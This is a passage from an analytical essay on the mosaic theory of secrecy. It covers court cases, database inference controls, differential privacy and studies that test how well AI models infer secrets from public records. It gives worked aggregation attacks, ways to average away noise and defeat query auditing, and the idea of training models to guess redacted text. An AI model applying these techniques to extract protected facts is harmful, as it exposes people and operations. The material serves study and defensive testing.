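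The Supreme Court adopted the idea in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Two requesters wanted the names of the institutions and researchers behind MKULTRA, a CIA program of the 1950s and 1960s that included secret drug experiments on people. At least 80 institutions and 185 researchers had taken part. The Court let the agency withhold even the institutions' names, because someone who knew the field could often deduce a researcher's identity from the institution.

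Naming a department with one specialist in hypnosis would identify that specialist, but naming a medical school with two hundred doctors might not. This could have been checked for each institution, but the Court didn't require it. The Court accepted the CIA director's judgment that the inference was possible, because a 1947 statute made the director responsible for protecting intelligence sources. The statute allowed the agency to use Exemption 3, so it didn't have to prove that disclosure would cause damage.

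After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government used the theory to justify withholding a full list of the names of more than a thousand people detained in its investigation. In *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003), the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal by two votes to one. The majority accepted that terrorist groups could learn from a complete list which of their members the government had found, how the investigation was progressing and which routes into the country were still safe.

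The government's opponents replied that detainees could hire lawyers and telephone their families, so a group whose member had disappeared could already find out. The majority answered that some detainees might stay silent, and that scattered names reveal less than a full list. That is true, but a full list reveals much about an investigation only if the names on it are relevant to it. The Justice Department's own inspector general reported in the same month that the FBI in New York had made little attempt to separate people with suspected links to terrorism from immigrants whom agents had come across by chance. Judge David Tatel wrote in dissent that the majority had turned deference into acquiescence.

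Other judges had been more skeptical. In 2002 two appeals courts heard the same mosaic argument for closing all deportation hearings in cases the government considered of special interest to the investigation. The court in Philadelphia accepted the argument, but the one in Cincinnati rejected it in *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft*, partly because the same reasoning would let the government close any hearing, including criminal trials.

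### The FBI's own test

The FBI once tested whether the mosaic effect was real. In a 1982 article, its director, William Webster, described the test, Operation Mosaic, and argued that people could combine innocuous records released under FOIA with other releases, or with what they already knew, to expose informants and investigations. In support, he quoted *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), which had compared a piece of intelligence to a piece of a jigsaw puzzle. The Department of Justice's summary of *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2018) calls the operation a "research and public relations effort" of the mid-to-late 1970s. The FBI did test the effect, but its interest in publicity could have biased the result.

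Ryan Shapiro, a researcher who has filed many FOIA requests, asked for the records of it. The FBI's searches found files that it first listed as responsive but later said were irrelevant or had been destroyed. A lower court accepted this, but the D.C. Circuit reversed most of that ruling in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* in December 2019. The FBI hadn't explained why some of the files were irrelevant or shown how it knew that others no longer existed.

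It had also dismissed three files containing the words "Operation Mosaic" by saying only that they concerned counterintelligence and organized crime, the two programs in which, according to Webster's article, the effect was perhaps greatest. The court sent the case back for better explanations without ruling on mosaic theory itself.

In a separate case, Shapiro's requests became an example of the mosaic effect. When the FBI answers a FOIA request, it produces "search slips" that list the files it found. Shapiro and others also requested these slips. Lawfare reports that the case involved 58 of Shapiro's requests. A single slip reveals little, but someone with dozens of them, made for different names and search terms, can compare which files recur and begin to see who is connected to an investigation.

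The FBI wanted to withhold all such slips in investigative cases. A blanket refusal has an advantage, because if an agency releases every harmless slip, each refusal signals that there is something to hide. Judge Randolph Moss nevertheless rejected the FBI's blanket policies in 2016, as he recounts in his 2017 opinion for the D.C. District Court, *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice*. The 2017 opinion allowed the bureau to withhold slips case by case and found that the disputed slips belonged to a "complex mosaic" relating to current operations. The Department of Justice's summary of that ruling, *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2017), describes the FBI's burden as "modest", since it only had to show logically how the records might help someone get around the law.

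These rulings are more demanding than *Sims*. The FBI had to specify which records, held by which kind of requester, would support which inference, but it didn't have to show that anyone could actually make the inference.

### Pozen's critique and the case for deference

The best-known criticism is *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, by the legal scholar David Pozen, published in the Yale Law Journal in 2005. Pozen accepts that adversaries combine harmless facts, but objects to how agencies and courts have applied this idea. An agency that invokes the theory predicts that an unnamed adversary might someday combine the record with other, unnamed records. No evidence can disprove this prediction. Even if nobody has misused similar records, someone still might, and showing that the record looks useless doesn't help, because under the theory, pieces of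 a mosaic look useless on their own.

Mosaic theory is also convenient for agencies because nothing can refute a claim based on it. Pozen found that agencies asserted the theory more aggressively after 2001, and argued that judges should examine such claims more closely than precedent required. FOIA presumes that records should be disclosed. Mosaic theory can reverse that presumption, because the less sensitive a record looks, the better it fits the argument for withholding it.

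One argument for deferring to agencies is that judges see less of the relevant intelligence. A judge reads one file and perhaps a few secret affidavits, while the agency may know from an informant that an adversary already has two of the three facts needed to infer a secret. Wrongly withholding a record is also easier to correct than wrongly releasing it, because a court can order the release later but can't recall a record once it is out. When Congress strengthened judicial review of classified records in 1974, the committee that settled the final text still expected judges to give agencies' affidavits substantial weight.

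This is a good reason to listen to the agency about what an adversary knows, but a weaker reason to accept the agency's conclusion. An official who decides whether to release a record will be blamed if its release does harm, but almost never if its secrecy does, so the official will err toward withholding even in good faith. The harm from wrongful secrecy also can't always be undone. A family that found out in 2003 where a relative had been held in 2001 found out too late to help. And judges can study sensitive records in private, which removes much of the danger of asking the agency harder questions.

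The two sides disagree more about how much an agency must show than about whether mosaics exist. Pozen's objection would be much weaker if the agency had to name the inference it feared and someone could check whether a reader could make it. Until recently, that check would have required a team of analysts for every disputed record.

### Whether models strengthen the argument or test it

Capable models make the government's general premise more plausible. The judges in *Halkin* had to imagine a foreign service with enough staff to fit together thousands of pieces of information, whereas an AI agent now does much of that work for a few dollars. Klein, a former chairman of the US government's privacy and civil liberties board, adds that adversaries could train models on stolen American documents, official releases and their own intelligence assessments, then use them to guess the redacted text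 in other documents. Documents that exist in both redacted and complete form would be especially good training material. Klein concedes that most of the guesses might be wrong, but analysts could check the promising ones, and a few correct guesses would make the effort worthwhile.

A black box in a redacted sentence shows how long the hidden text is, sometimes to the exact number of characters, and the surrounding words narrow the possibilities. Two Canadian oversight bodies avoid revealing the length by replacing the secret passage with a short general description in brackets. But the public then no longer sees the original document, so Klein wants the replacement words to be drafted by the court or committee that wrote the document, rather than the agency checking it for secrets.

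Klein also points out that a record that is safe against this year's models may not be safe against next year's, and that nobody can withdraw it once it is public. Earlier mosaic cases didn't have this difficulty. Taken to its extreme, the concern would justify withholding nearly everything, since no one can say what models in 2030 will infer. But Klein calls a drastic cut in transparency "deeply misguided", because intelligence agencies depend on public trust, and recommends that agencies test proposed releases against models instead.

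The same kind of test could answer part of Pozen's objection. To make a mosaic claim is to say, in Bayesian terms, that a record has a high likelihood ratio for some secret, given what the adversary already has. Suppose the gang on Vessa knows about the night tugs and the airspace closure, and a requester asks for the hospital's blood order. If the hospital orders blood independently of the port, the blood order raises the chance of an operation from 38 to 71 percent, and the navy has a strong case for withholding it. If both act under the standing order for night movements, the blood order adds no evidence beyond the tugs and the navy has no case, though under traditional mosaic theory it could write the same affidavit in both situations.

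An agency could give a model the public record with and without the disputed document and ask it about the secret. A judge could look at the results in private. Two outcomes would count against the agency:

- The model works out the secret without the document, so withholding it protects little.
- The model does no better with the document than without it, even when it also has the other pieces that the agency believes the adversary holds.

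The second result would be weaker evidence than the first, because a model's failure doesn't prove that a better one would fail. The agency also knows the answer, so it could write questions that lead the model to it. A requester's expert might have to help design the test, which is awkward when the expert may not know the secret. And an agency could respond to any failure by imagining one more missing piece, but it would have to name that piece, which the government didn't have to do in *Sims* or in the detainee case.

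FOIA already gives judges some grounds for asking how a release would cause harm. Since 2016 agencies have generally been able to withhold a record only if they reasonably foresee that releasing it would harm an interest that an exemption protects. In *Reporters Committee v. FBI* (2021), the D.C. Circuit required a "focused and concrete" explanation of that harm. The case concerned internal deliberations, and judges may well demand less in national security cases. The requirement also doesn't extend to Exemption 3, so the CIA could keep using the statute from *Sims* to withhold records.

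On balance, AI models strengthen the general claim that unclassified facts can be dangerous when combined, but they also give an agency less excuse for not demonstrating the danger in a particular case. If an agency tells a court that any cheap chatbot could infer the secret from those facts, it can reasonably expect the judge to ask whether it has tested that claim with one.

### Private people who work out a secret

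Suppose a journalist reads the tug roster, the blood order and the airspace notice, and publishes an article saying the navy will land on Vessa on 12 May. Under American rules, the navy could not classify the article, because the government didn't produce it and doesn't own or control it. The Department of Defense applies the same principle to private research done without access to the relevant classified information. The government may classify such research only if it first acquires an ownership interest or the researcher asks for protection.

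The journalist's inference doesn't declassify the plan either. Officers who know the plan must still protect it and may not confirm that the article is right. In 1975, when Marchetti's publisher returned to court, the judges also distinguished a reporter's guess from a statement by someone in a position to know.

The Espionage Act of 1917, a criminal law older than the classification system, protects information "relating to the national defense" whether or not it is marked classified. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of a Soviet agent and the American naval intelligence employee who had sold him reports on Japanese activities. The Court read the phrase broadly, but held that the Act was not too vague because prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended, or had reason to believe, that the information would harm the United States or help a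 foreign nation. It added that prosecutors could hardly prove this for reports that Congress or the military had published.

*United States v. Heine* (1945) is the American case closest to that of an AI agent searching the web. Edmund Heine, a naturalized American, collected facts about the American aircraft industry from magazines, newspapers, catalogs and conversations, and sent reports to Germany before the United States entered the war. A jury convicted him of conspiring to violate the Espionage Act. Judge Learned Hand's court overturned that conviction because the facts were open to anyone "willing to take the pains to find, sift and collate" them. Hand reasoned that the armed services decide what to keep secret, and if they let facts circulate, a private person may gather them. The court upheld Heine's conviction for failing to register as a foreign agent.

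Heine had intended to help Germany and had sifted and collated the facts himself, but the court did not find this enough for an espionage conviction. The ruling is therefore strong protection for the journalist, who has no such intention. But it comes from one appeals court, and it concerned facts that the services had not tried to withhold. If the Vessa navy kept its plan closely guarded and the journalist reconstructed it, a prosecutor could argue that only traces of the plan had been public. The defense would answer that the journalist never possessed the plan, just a conclusion that happened to match it.

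A prosecutor would have an easier case in wartime, when a separate part of the Act punishes anyone who collects, publishes or communicates information about the movement of troops or ships, intending it to reach the enemy. As written, this could cover someone who sent the gang an inference drawn entirely from public records. The journalist's best defense would again be lack of intent, while the spy would do best to rely on *Heine*.

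Prosecutors have had difficulty pursuing even private people who received leaks. In 2005 they charged two lobbyists for a pro-Israel organization who had passed on information from a Pentagon official. The judge required proof that the information was closely held and that the lobbyists knew disclosure could do harm, and in 2009 the government dropped the case. A defendant who had only public records would be in a stronger position.

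A model can't be a defendant, so any liability would fall on its user or developer. The user's position would be much like the journalist's or Heine's, depending on what the user meant to do with the answer. A developer whose model answers millions of questions normally doesn't know that one answer describes a real operation, so it is hard to see how a prosecutor could prove intent or reason to believe. A warning from the government might change this, but it would also have to confirm that there was something to protect. American courts don't seem to have decided such a case yet.

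### Nuclear weapons and the "born secret" rule

Nuclear data is the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, all data about the design of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material and its use for energy is "Restricted Data" unless the government has removed it from that category. The definition says nothing about who produced the data. A physicist who sketches a bomb at home may therefore create a secret without ever having seen a government document, which is why people call such data "born secret". (Patent law has a milder exception, under which the government can keep a private invention secret if granting the patent would harm national security.)

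The government tried to enforce the rule against an inference in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from published sources, factory tours and interviews. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing his article. It argued, among other things, that public facts could become subject to classification once someone had combined them and the result was dangerous enough.

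Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication of the article. He found that it contained important concepts that were not public, and he gave weight to the skill needed to ask the right questions, recognize which facts mattered and make the right guesses. He thought the assembled article could still be harmful even if its pieces were available.

That part of the reasoning is less convincing now. If the article was dangerous because few people could do what Morland did, a model that can do it makes any one article less important and the scattered public sources more important. A court that followed Warren's reasoning today might have to worry about those sources as well as the article.

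No higher court ruled on the order. While the appeal was pending, a newspaper published a letter in which another amateur, Charles Hansen, described similar ideas. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article in November 1979. The born-secret rule remains law, but it is uncertain whether it would survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which allows courts to block publication only in extreme cases. The rule would also do little to help a navy keep a planned raid secret, since it covers nuclear data and not ship movements.

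### Norway punished the compilation

Norwegian courts reached the opposite result from *Heine*. In 1979, Nils Petter Gleditsch, a Norwegian peace researcher, and Owen Wilkes, a colleague from New Zealand, published a report on intelligence installations in Norway. They had used sources such as telephone directories and looked at antennas visible from outside the fences. Prosecutors charged them under the country's secrecy laws. An Oslo court convicted them in 1981 and gave them suspended prison sentences, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 1982.

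The Norwegian courts accepted that facts could together be secret even if each one was accessible, and that compiling them could be a crime. In effect, they applied the idea behind classification by compilation to people who had never worked for the government. An American prosecutor with the same evidence would have had to overcome *Heine* and the First Amendment.

In principle, the Norwegian approach protects a secret more fully, because the state can punish whoever compiled the facts. But the trial began after the report was already out, and prosecuting the researchers showed every foreign intelligence service that the state took their conclusions seriously. The approach also relied on the compilers being two identifiable people in Oslo. The same law would be much harder to apply to an anonymous user abroad who asked an open-weight model to read the directories.

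## Measuring what a set of records gives away

Officials and judges have mostly argued about mosaics without measuring them. Database designers have worked on a smaller version of the problem since the 1970s, because their systems had to answer questions about groups of people without disclosing anything about any one person. Their methods work fairly well for statistics but less well for secrets about a whole organization, so researchers have begun to test what AI models can infer from the documents themselves.

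### How two permitted totals reveal one person's pay

In an aggregation attack, someone gathers many permitted answers or records to learn a fact that none of them was supposed to disclose. Suppose the Vessa navy's pay office gives outside researchers totals but refuses any question about fewer than 20 people. A researcher asks how much danger pay the 41 officers at the main port received in April, and the answer is $61,500. The researcher then asks about the 40 officers there who are not divers, and the answer is $58,300. Both questions follow the rule, but by subtracting one answer from the other, the researcher learns that the port's only diver received $3,200.

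The office could also refuse questions about groups that overlap heavily, as these two do, but that would only slow the attack. Suppose, for simplicity, that the office answers questions about pairs of officers, as long as no two pairs share more than one person. Ames and Brandt together received $7,000, Ames and Cole $8,000, and Brandt and Cole $9,000. Adding the two totals that include Ames and subtracting the one that doesn't leaves $6,000, which is twice Ames's pay. Larger groups require more questions, but a program can ask them all.

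Query auditing is a more ambitious defense. The office keeps a history of each user's questions and refuses any question whose answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal a forbidden fact. *Secure Databases* (1979) describes two sets, the facts a user knows and the facts the user must not know. Each answer adds to the first set, and security fails when the two sets overlap. An auditor would therefore answer the question about all 41 officers and then refuse the one about the 40.

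But the office can't see what the researcher has learned elsewhere. If a colleague asks the question about the 40 officers, neither person's query history looks suspicious. Lecture notes from the University of Waterloo describe auditing as costly and ineffective against users who work together. AI developers who monitor their models' users face the same difficulty. Refusing a question can also reveal information, because it suggests to the researcher that the two groups differ by very few people.

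### Why differential privacy doesn't hide an operation

Another defense is to add a small random error, called noise, to every answer. If each danger-pay total is off by a few thousand dollars, the difference between two totals reveals little about the diver. But if the office draws new noise each time, the researcher can ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, which shrinks the typical error to a tenth. The office therefore has to track how much all its answers reveal together.

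Differential privacy is a mathematical way to measure what a set of records gives away. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), says it quantifies the privacy risk to individuals whose information appears in a dataset, and that the US Census Bureau and large technology companies already use it.

The definition compares two versions of a database that differ only in one person's record. A method of publishing figures is differentially private if no possible output is more than e^ε times as probable with one version as with the other, where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is a number the publisher chooses. This makes e^ε a ceiling on the likelihood ratio that the published figures can give anyone about one person's record. If ε is 0.1, the ceiling is about 1.11, so the figures can raise a reader's estimate of the chance that the diver is in the data from 50 percent to at most 52.5 percent. The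 ε values of separate answers add up. A hundred answers at 0.1 each come to 10, which raises the ceiling to about 22,000 and leaves the diver with almost no guaranteed protection.

This protects individual people, but not a large event that involves many of them. Suppose the naval hospital publishes the number of marines who have a medical check each week, with ε set to 0.1. The noise typically changes the figure by about 10. In a normal week 50 marines have a check, but in the week before the landing 600 do. The hospital might publish 590 or 612 for that week. Nobody can tell whether a particular marine had a check, but anyone can see that several hundred marines are getting ready for something. Strava's heat map, which exposed bases without naming any runners, had a similar weakness.

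To hide the extra 550 checks, the hospital would have to add noise of many hundreds, which would make its figures useless for planning. Many traces also aren't statistics, such as the coordinates of an airspace closure. If the aviation authority added a random error to those, an airliner could fly into the battle.

### The secret phone book

Military databases have long had a problem that resembles the mosaic effect more closely. The traditional example is an intelligence agency's phone book, in which each entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1990s study by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for a computer security center at the NSA, distinguishes this from the simpler case in which the secret is a link between two kinds of fact. For example, the names of companies and government agencies may be public, while the agency that a company works for is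 secret. A database designer can protect these links by putting them in a separate table and restricting access to it. This doesn't work for a phone book, because every entry is of the same kind and the danger depends on how many of them someone has.

The report describes several defenses, each with faults. If a book has 1,000 entries and any collection of more than 300 is sensitive, the agency can divide it into ten blocks of 100 and let each employee see three. But an employee who needs a number from a fourth block can't get it, and two employees with different blocks can pool 600 entries. Auditing usually catches people who collect too many entries only afterward, and may miss those who take a few at a time. Classifying every entry would protect the book, but employees without a clearance couldn't use it. A telephone operator who gives out one number at a time can check that callers already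 know whom they want, and would notice someone who asked for 300 numbers, but this is too slow if there are many requests.

Ashby and colleagues also point out that an agency can't set a sensible limit until it knows what it is protecting. The secret might be the size of the staff, the names of certain employees or the skills of one department, and each would call for a different limit. Their example is an Army list of units, which is classified as a whole because it shows how well the Army can fight. Hiding the combat units might not be enough, because a reader could perhaps estimate the Army's strength from its communications units. Some researchers considered rules based on the size of a collection fundamentally unsound.

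Checking for a specific secret is easier. *Inference and Cover Stories*, an NSA journal article released in 2011, gives the example of an organization whose work on Russian is classified. Its unclassified database entry lists its specialty only as "Language" but includes its real phone number. A reader can look up the number in an unclassified phone book, find the employees who share it, look up their education and conclude that the organization works on Russian. The article proposes searching the database's design for chains of unclassified tables that connect the same facts as a classified one. A program can do this before the database contains any data, but it will not find a chain that passes through a newspaper or the reader's own knowledge.

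Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994) likewise argued in *Aggregation in Relational Databases* that an owner should be able to name the particular secrets a database must not disclose. An owner with such a list can also test ordinary documents against it.

### Testing a record before its release

Klein recommended testing proposed releases against AI models. To test the hospital's blood order, the navy writes down its secrets as questions with known answers. Several models then try to answer each question from the public tug roster and airspace notice, first without the blood order and then with it, and the navy records how their answers change. The table shows invented results for the best model, which tried each question 20 times.

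| Question | No records | Public records | Public records and blood order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where will the navy go? | 5% right | 95% right | 95% right |
| On which day? | 5% right | 80% right | 85% right |
| Is it an attack or an exercise? | 50% right | 50% right | 85% right |

The model can work out the place without the blood order, so withholding the order wouldn't keep the place secret. With the blood order, the model got the day right in only one more attempt out of 20, which could easily be chance. But the blood order helps the model a great deal in telling an attack from an exercise, which is a reason to withhold it. The attempts with no records show how much the model can guess or already knows from its training.

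The navy should also give the models records from past exercises, because a model might answer "attack" whenever the records include a blood order. If a model answers "attack" in 85 percent of attempts with the real records and in 60 percent with exercise records, its answer has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. The navy should look at the best model's result rather than the average, because an adversary can use the best model. If four models stay at 50 percent and a fifth rises to 100 percent, the average is only 60 percent.

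The public records have to include earlier versions of the document under review. *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk* (Rollings and Oard, 2025) describes a classified message sent to Colin Powell in 1987 that the government released twice with different redactions. One version shows that the subject was Egypt's military debt but hides a question about whether American aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean were nuclear-powered. The other shows the question but hides the mention of Egypt. The Washington Post had reported in 1984 that Egypt had let a nuclear-powered American ship through the Suez Canal for the first time. With both versions and the newspaper article, a reader can work out that officials were discussing debt relief as a way to get nuclear-powered ships through the canal. Software can easily find earlier versions of a document, but finding the newspaper article is much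 harder.

Testing records one at a time can also miss a danger. If the tugs and the blood order follow the same standing order, removing either record changes nothing because the other still reveals the movement, so both pass the test. The navy can catch this by also comparing the results with all the records under review and with none of them. If the whole batch changes the results but no single record does, the navy has to test combinations. For 20 records there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so a reviewer may have to settle for removing the most revealing record, testing again and repeating.

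The list of questions is itself highly sensitive. As Al Ameen points out, sending such material to an outside company to learn how much it reveals defeats the purpose, so the navy would have to run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own computers. The best of these are some months behind the strongest commercial models, so a record that barely passes may not be safe against an adversary who uses a better model.

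The test also can't determine how much risk is acceptable, which Rollings and Oard call a question of policy. It helps to ask the models for probabilities as well as answers. A record that raises a model's estimate from 5 to 12 percent may spoil the surprise, because the gang on Vessa posts extra guards when its own estimate is above about 9 percent.

### Four thousand test secrets

Rollings and Oard tried this kind of test on a large scale. Their secrets were the answers to 4,000 questions from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. In their example, the secret is that Jack Lemmon won a best actor award. One text says he was the lead actor in *The Apartment*, and another says the film won the award for best lead actor.

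Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which together contained the answer. The researchers treated one of these two as the record under review and the other nine paragraphs as already public. The reviewed paragraph usually had about four sentences. The researchers removed each sentence in turn and checked whether a model that had answered the question correctly now got it wrong.

| Reader | Secrets inferred | Removing one sentence could prevent it | No single removal could |
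|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Retriever | 2,722 | 639 | 2,083 |
| GPT-4o | 2,370 | 990 | 1,380 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,935 | 1,032 | 903 |
| Older neural network | 1,697 | 261 | 1,436 |

The strongest reader was Beam Retriever, a system built for questions that require several passages. It inferred 2,083 of the 4,000 secrets no matter which single sentence the researchers removed. In some of these cases, two sentences in the reviewed paragraph each gave the secret away, so removing both might have protected it. In others, the nine public paragraphs were enough, or the model had learned the answer in training. Withholding the whole paragraph would have been useless only in these last two situations, and the total of 2,083 doesn't show how many cases were of these two kinds.

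Trying every sentence is practical for a short paragraph but not for a large archive, so the researchers also asked the models which sentence to remove. GPT-4o and Llama each chose a sentence that worked in 54 percent of the cases where one existed. When the models could suggest two sentences, the figures were 49 and 62 percent. Rollings and Oard describe this as no better than random, which is fair for the two-sentence results, since picking two of four sentences at random would find the right one half the time. A single random pick should succeed only about a quarter of the time unless several sentences would have worked, so the models may have done somewhat better than chance with one suggestion. Beam Retriever's suggestions worked in 94 percent of its cases.

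Removing sentences that one model needs to infer a secret often doesn't stop another model. Removals that worked against GPT-4o achieved less than half of the possible protection against Beam Retriever, and removals that worked against Beam Retriever achieved 29 percent of the possible protection against GPT-4o. Deleting a sentence that contained the secret answer did slightly better against GPT-4o, at 35 percent. A reviewer who tests with one model therefore learns mostly how to stop that model, and testing with two prompts for the same model is a poor substitute for testing with two different models.

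The language models date from 2024, and current ones would surely infer more of the secrets. They may also be better at choosing what to remove, but inferring more doesn't guarantee that. In these experiments, the reader that inferred the most was a poor guide to what to remove to stop the other readers.

In a second experiment, the researchers chose 150 secrets from a network of about 4,200 simple facts, such as who appeared in which film. This time they counted the options a reviewer had for dealing with each one.

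| Situation | Secrets |
|---|---|
| Every model could infer it from the public facts alone | 21 |
| No model could infer it even with all the facts | 46 |
| Removing any single fact made no difference | 35 |
| Removing one fact made it harder to infer for at least one model | 48 |

A single redaction could help protect only about a third of the secrets. Nearly half were either already exposed or safe from these models, so the reviewer had nothing to decide. When the researchers chose secrets that clustered around the same people and topics, as real secrets probably do, the number that a single redaction could help protect rose from 48 to 72. A different model was also best at inferring these secrets. An agency that tests models on randomly chosen secrets could therefore pick the wrong model for its own secrets.

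### Separating leakage, reading and luck

A model's score on such questions depends on the leakage rate, reading accuracy and luck. Al Ameen puts this in a formula:

Acc = L · RA + G

Acc is the share of all questions that the reader gets right. L, the leakage rate, is the share of all questions that the record answers. RA, the reading accuracy, is the share of those answered questions that the reader gets right. G is the share of all questions that the reader gets right by a lucky guess, meaning that the record doesn't answer them.

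Suppose the Vessa navy has 200 secret questions, and the public record answers 50 of them, so L is 0.25. A bold reader gets 40 of those right, so RA is 0.80. It also guesses on the other 150 and gets 60 right, so G is 60 out of 200, or 0.30. Its score is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.30 = 0.50. A cautious reader gets 45 of the 50 right and leaves the rest blank. The navy then changes its records so that they answer only 20 of the questions, and tests the bold reader again.

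| Reader and record | Answerable questions right | Lucky guesses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold reader, original record | 40 of 50 | 60 of 150 | 50% |
| Cautious reader, original record | 45 of 50 | 0 of 150 | 22.5% |
| Bold reader, changed record | 16 of 20 | 72 of 180 | 44% |

The cautious reader reads better than the bold reader but scores less than half as much. The navy has cut the leakage rate from 25 to 10 percent, but the bold reader's score has fallen only from 50 to 44 percent. If the navy looked only at the score, it would conclude that its work had achieved almost nothing.

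Al Ameen's test of sixteen invented firms shows how much luck can matter in practice. The 128 questions produced 1,842 answers that he could score. Always giving the most common answer, without reading anything, was right 479 times. His own program, which reads the record and labels its guesses as guesses, was right 512 times, but 465 of those answers were guesses. Most of the correct guesses were "no". For example, few firms are about to be bought, so "no" is usually right, but a firm doesn't publish the fact that nobody is buying it. The four language models were right between 55 and 212 times, largely because they often declined to answer, as their instructions required when the evidence was insufficient.

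Even so, Al Ameen couldn't calculate the firms' leakage rate, because nobody had checked which answers the records supported. The 56 questions that no reader answered correctly are only a rough guide. There were 61 before he added another reader, and an even better reader might lower the count further. The count could also be too low, because a question left the list if one reader answered it correctly for one firm, perhaps by luck.

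To measure reading accuracy on its own, he wrote 235 true answers into news articles and added the articles to the firms' records, so he knew the records supported each answer. The language models found 51 to 73 percent of these answers. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because his scoring program couldn't judge 46 to 64 of each model's answers. His own reading program found 80 percent, but he had improved it using the same articles. When another model rewrote the facts as interviews, podcasts and analysts' notes, his reading program found only 16 percent. An agency that writes its own test documents could overestimate its program's accuracy in the same way.

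Asking a model for its evidence helps expose lucky guesses only if someone checks the evidence. Al Ameen had the models support their answers with quotations, and separate AI judges assessed whether each quotation established the answer. Among correct answers with word-for-word quotations, the judges found that the quotation established the answer in 65 percent of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the four models on this measure, and in 3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model. He proposes giving a model only its own quotation and asking the question again. If it can no longer answer, the quotation probably wasn't what led it to the answer.

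Guessing the most common answer was right 53 percent of the time on questions about sixteen invented individuals, compared with 26 percent for the firms. The problem becomes extreme with rare operations. If the Vessa navy attacks in 2 percent of weeks, a model that always predicts "no attack" will be right 98 percent of the time but miss every attack.

### Testing on real military secrets

None of these figures is an estimate of how many military secrets the public record gives away. HotpotQA used questions written so that a reader could answer them from two paragraphs, so the leakage rate was high by design. Al Ameen's firms and their records are invented. In both studies the readers received the right question and a manageable set of documents, whereas an adversary has to think of the question and search the whole internet for the evidence. Nobody was trying to mislead the readers, either.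 But an adversary may have informants or intercepted messages that supply the missing piece, which neither study includes.

An older experiment used real military secrets. Kent's *The Yale Report* describes a 627-page estimate of US combat forces on 1 September 1951. Al Ameen cites it as evidence that public sources alone could reproduce most of a classified order of battle (a list of military units and their strength). This is a striking result for people working without computers. But military units, like the camps in Xinjiang, last for years, so the result is weak evidence of whether the same people could have found the date of a raid.

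A government could run a modern version on its own past operations. It would need the public records as they stood before each operation, because later reports could reveal the outcome. It would also need models trained only on earlier material, because a model trained on reports of a raid could reproduce them instead of inferring the raid from the records. Outsiders couldn't check the results, and Rollings and Oard note that reproducing experiments on real secrets might mean waiting decades for the secrets to be released.

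If a small navy tested models on its only four past operations and the models inferred none of them, that would be encouraging but weak evidence that its records give little away. Models that could infer half of all such operations would still miss all four about one time in sixteen.

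## Reducing the traces an operation leaves

Once the Vessa navy knows which records reveal its operation, it has to decide what to do about them. Other offices publish most of these records, some of them keep civilians safe, and a clumsy attempt to hide one can attract attention. OPSEC approaches this decision in five steps: identify the critical information, study the threat, find the weaknesses, assess the risk, and only then apply countermeasures.

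### Deciding what to hide

Critical information is the short list of facts that the adversary must not learn. The navy needs to hide where its ships are going, when they will arrive and that they are coming to fight. The gang already knows that the navy has marines and would like the island back, so those facts don't belong on the list. The list should show how long each fact has to stay secret, in this case only until dawn on 12 May.

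Studying the threat means asking who might be looking, what they can read and what they would do with it. This avoids wasting effort on sources the adversary doesn't use. The gang can read public websites and use a chatbot, but it can't intercept encrypted radio. It posts extra guards when it thinks the chance of an attack is above about 9 percent.

The navy finds the weaknesses by following the operation from the first order to the last, as the Purple Dragon teams did, and listing every trace and who published it. This step includes tests with AI models. The list will probably grow beyond the three familiar records to include canceled leave, procurement notices and a sailor's bet, which a betting ban might not prevent.

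Assessing the risk means comparing the harm a trace could do with the burden of dealing with it. The table uses the likelihood ratios from the earlier example. It assumes that the gang never expected to see the missing records, so the gang learns nothing from their absence.

| Records the gang can read | Chance of an operation | Extra guards? |
|---|---|---|
| Night tugs, blood order and airspace closure | 71% | Yes |
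| Night tugs and airspace closure | 38% | Yes |
| Blood order and airspace closure | 29% | Yes |
| Airspace closure only | 9.3% | Yes, barely |
| Blood order only | 7.5% | No |

The blood order is the easiest record for the navy to hide because it comes from a military hospital, but hiding it alone achieves nothing. The navy also has to deal with the records of the tugs and the closure, which civilian offices publish.

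### Delay

Delaying publication works when information only needs to stay secret for a short time. If the harbor office always posted its roster the day after each movement, the gang would read about the tugs on 13 May. Shipping agents would be worse off, because they use the roster to plan. The airspace warning can't be delayed, because pilots need it before the shooting starts.

Delaying publication fails if someone else publishes the same fact sooner. For example, a ship-tracking site might show the tugs at work. An adversary can also learn from old records what to look for. The gang can use a year of past rosters to learn how unusual night tugs are, then use that to judge what it sees live from the harbor wall.

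The best-documented recent case is Planet Labs, which photographs most of the world's land every day with more than 200 satellites. *Blind Spots* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes how the company restricted its pictures of the Middle East in stages after the war with Iran began on 28 February. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to adopt the last of these restrictions.

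| Date in 2026 | Planet's policy |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Four-day delay for new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones |
| About 10 March | Fourteen-day delay, extended to all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
| 4 April | Images from about 9 March onward withheld indefinitely, with case-by-case exceptions |
| July | Planet starts to restore access |
| November | Access only partly restored |

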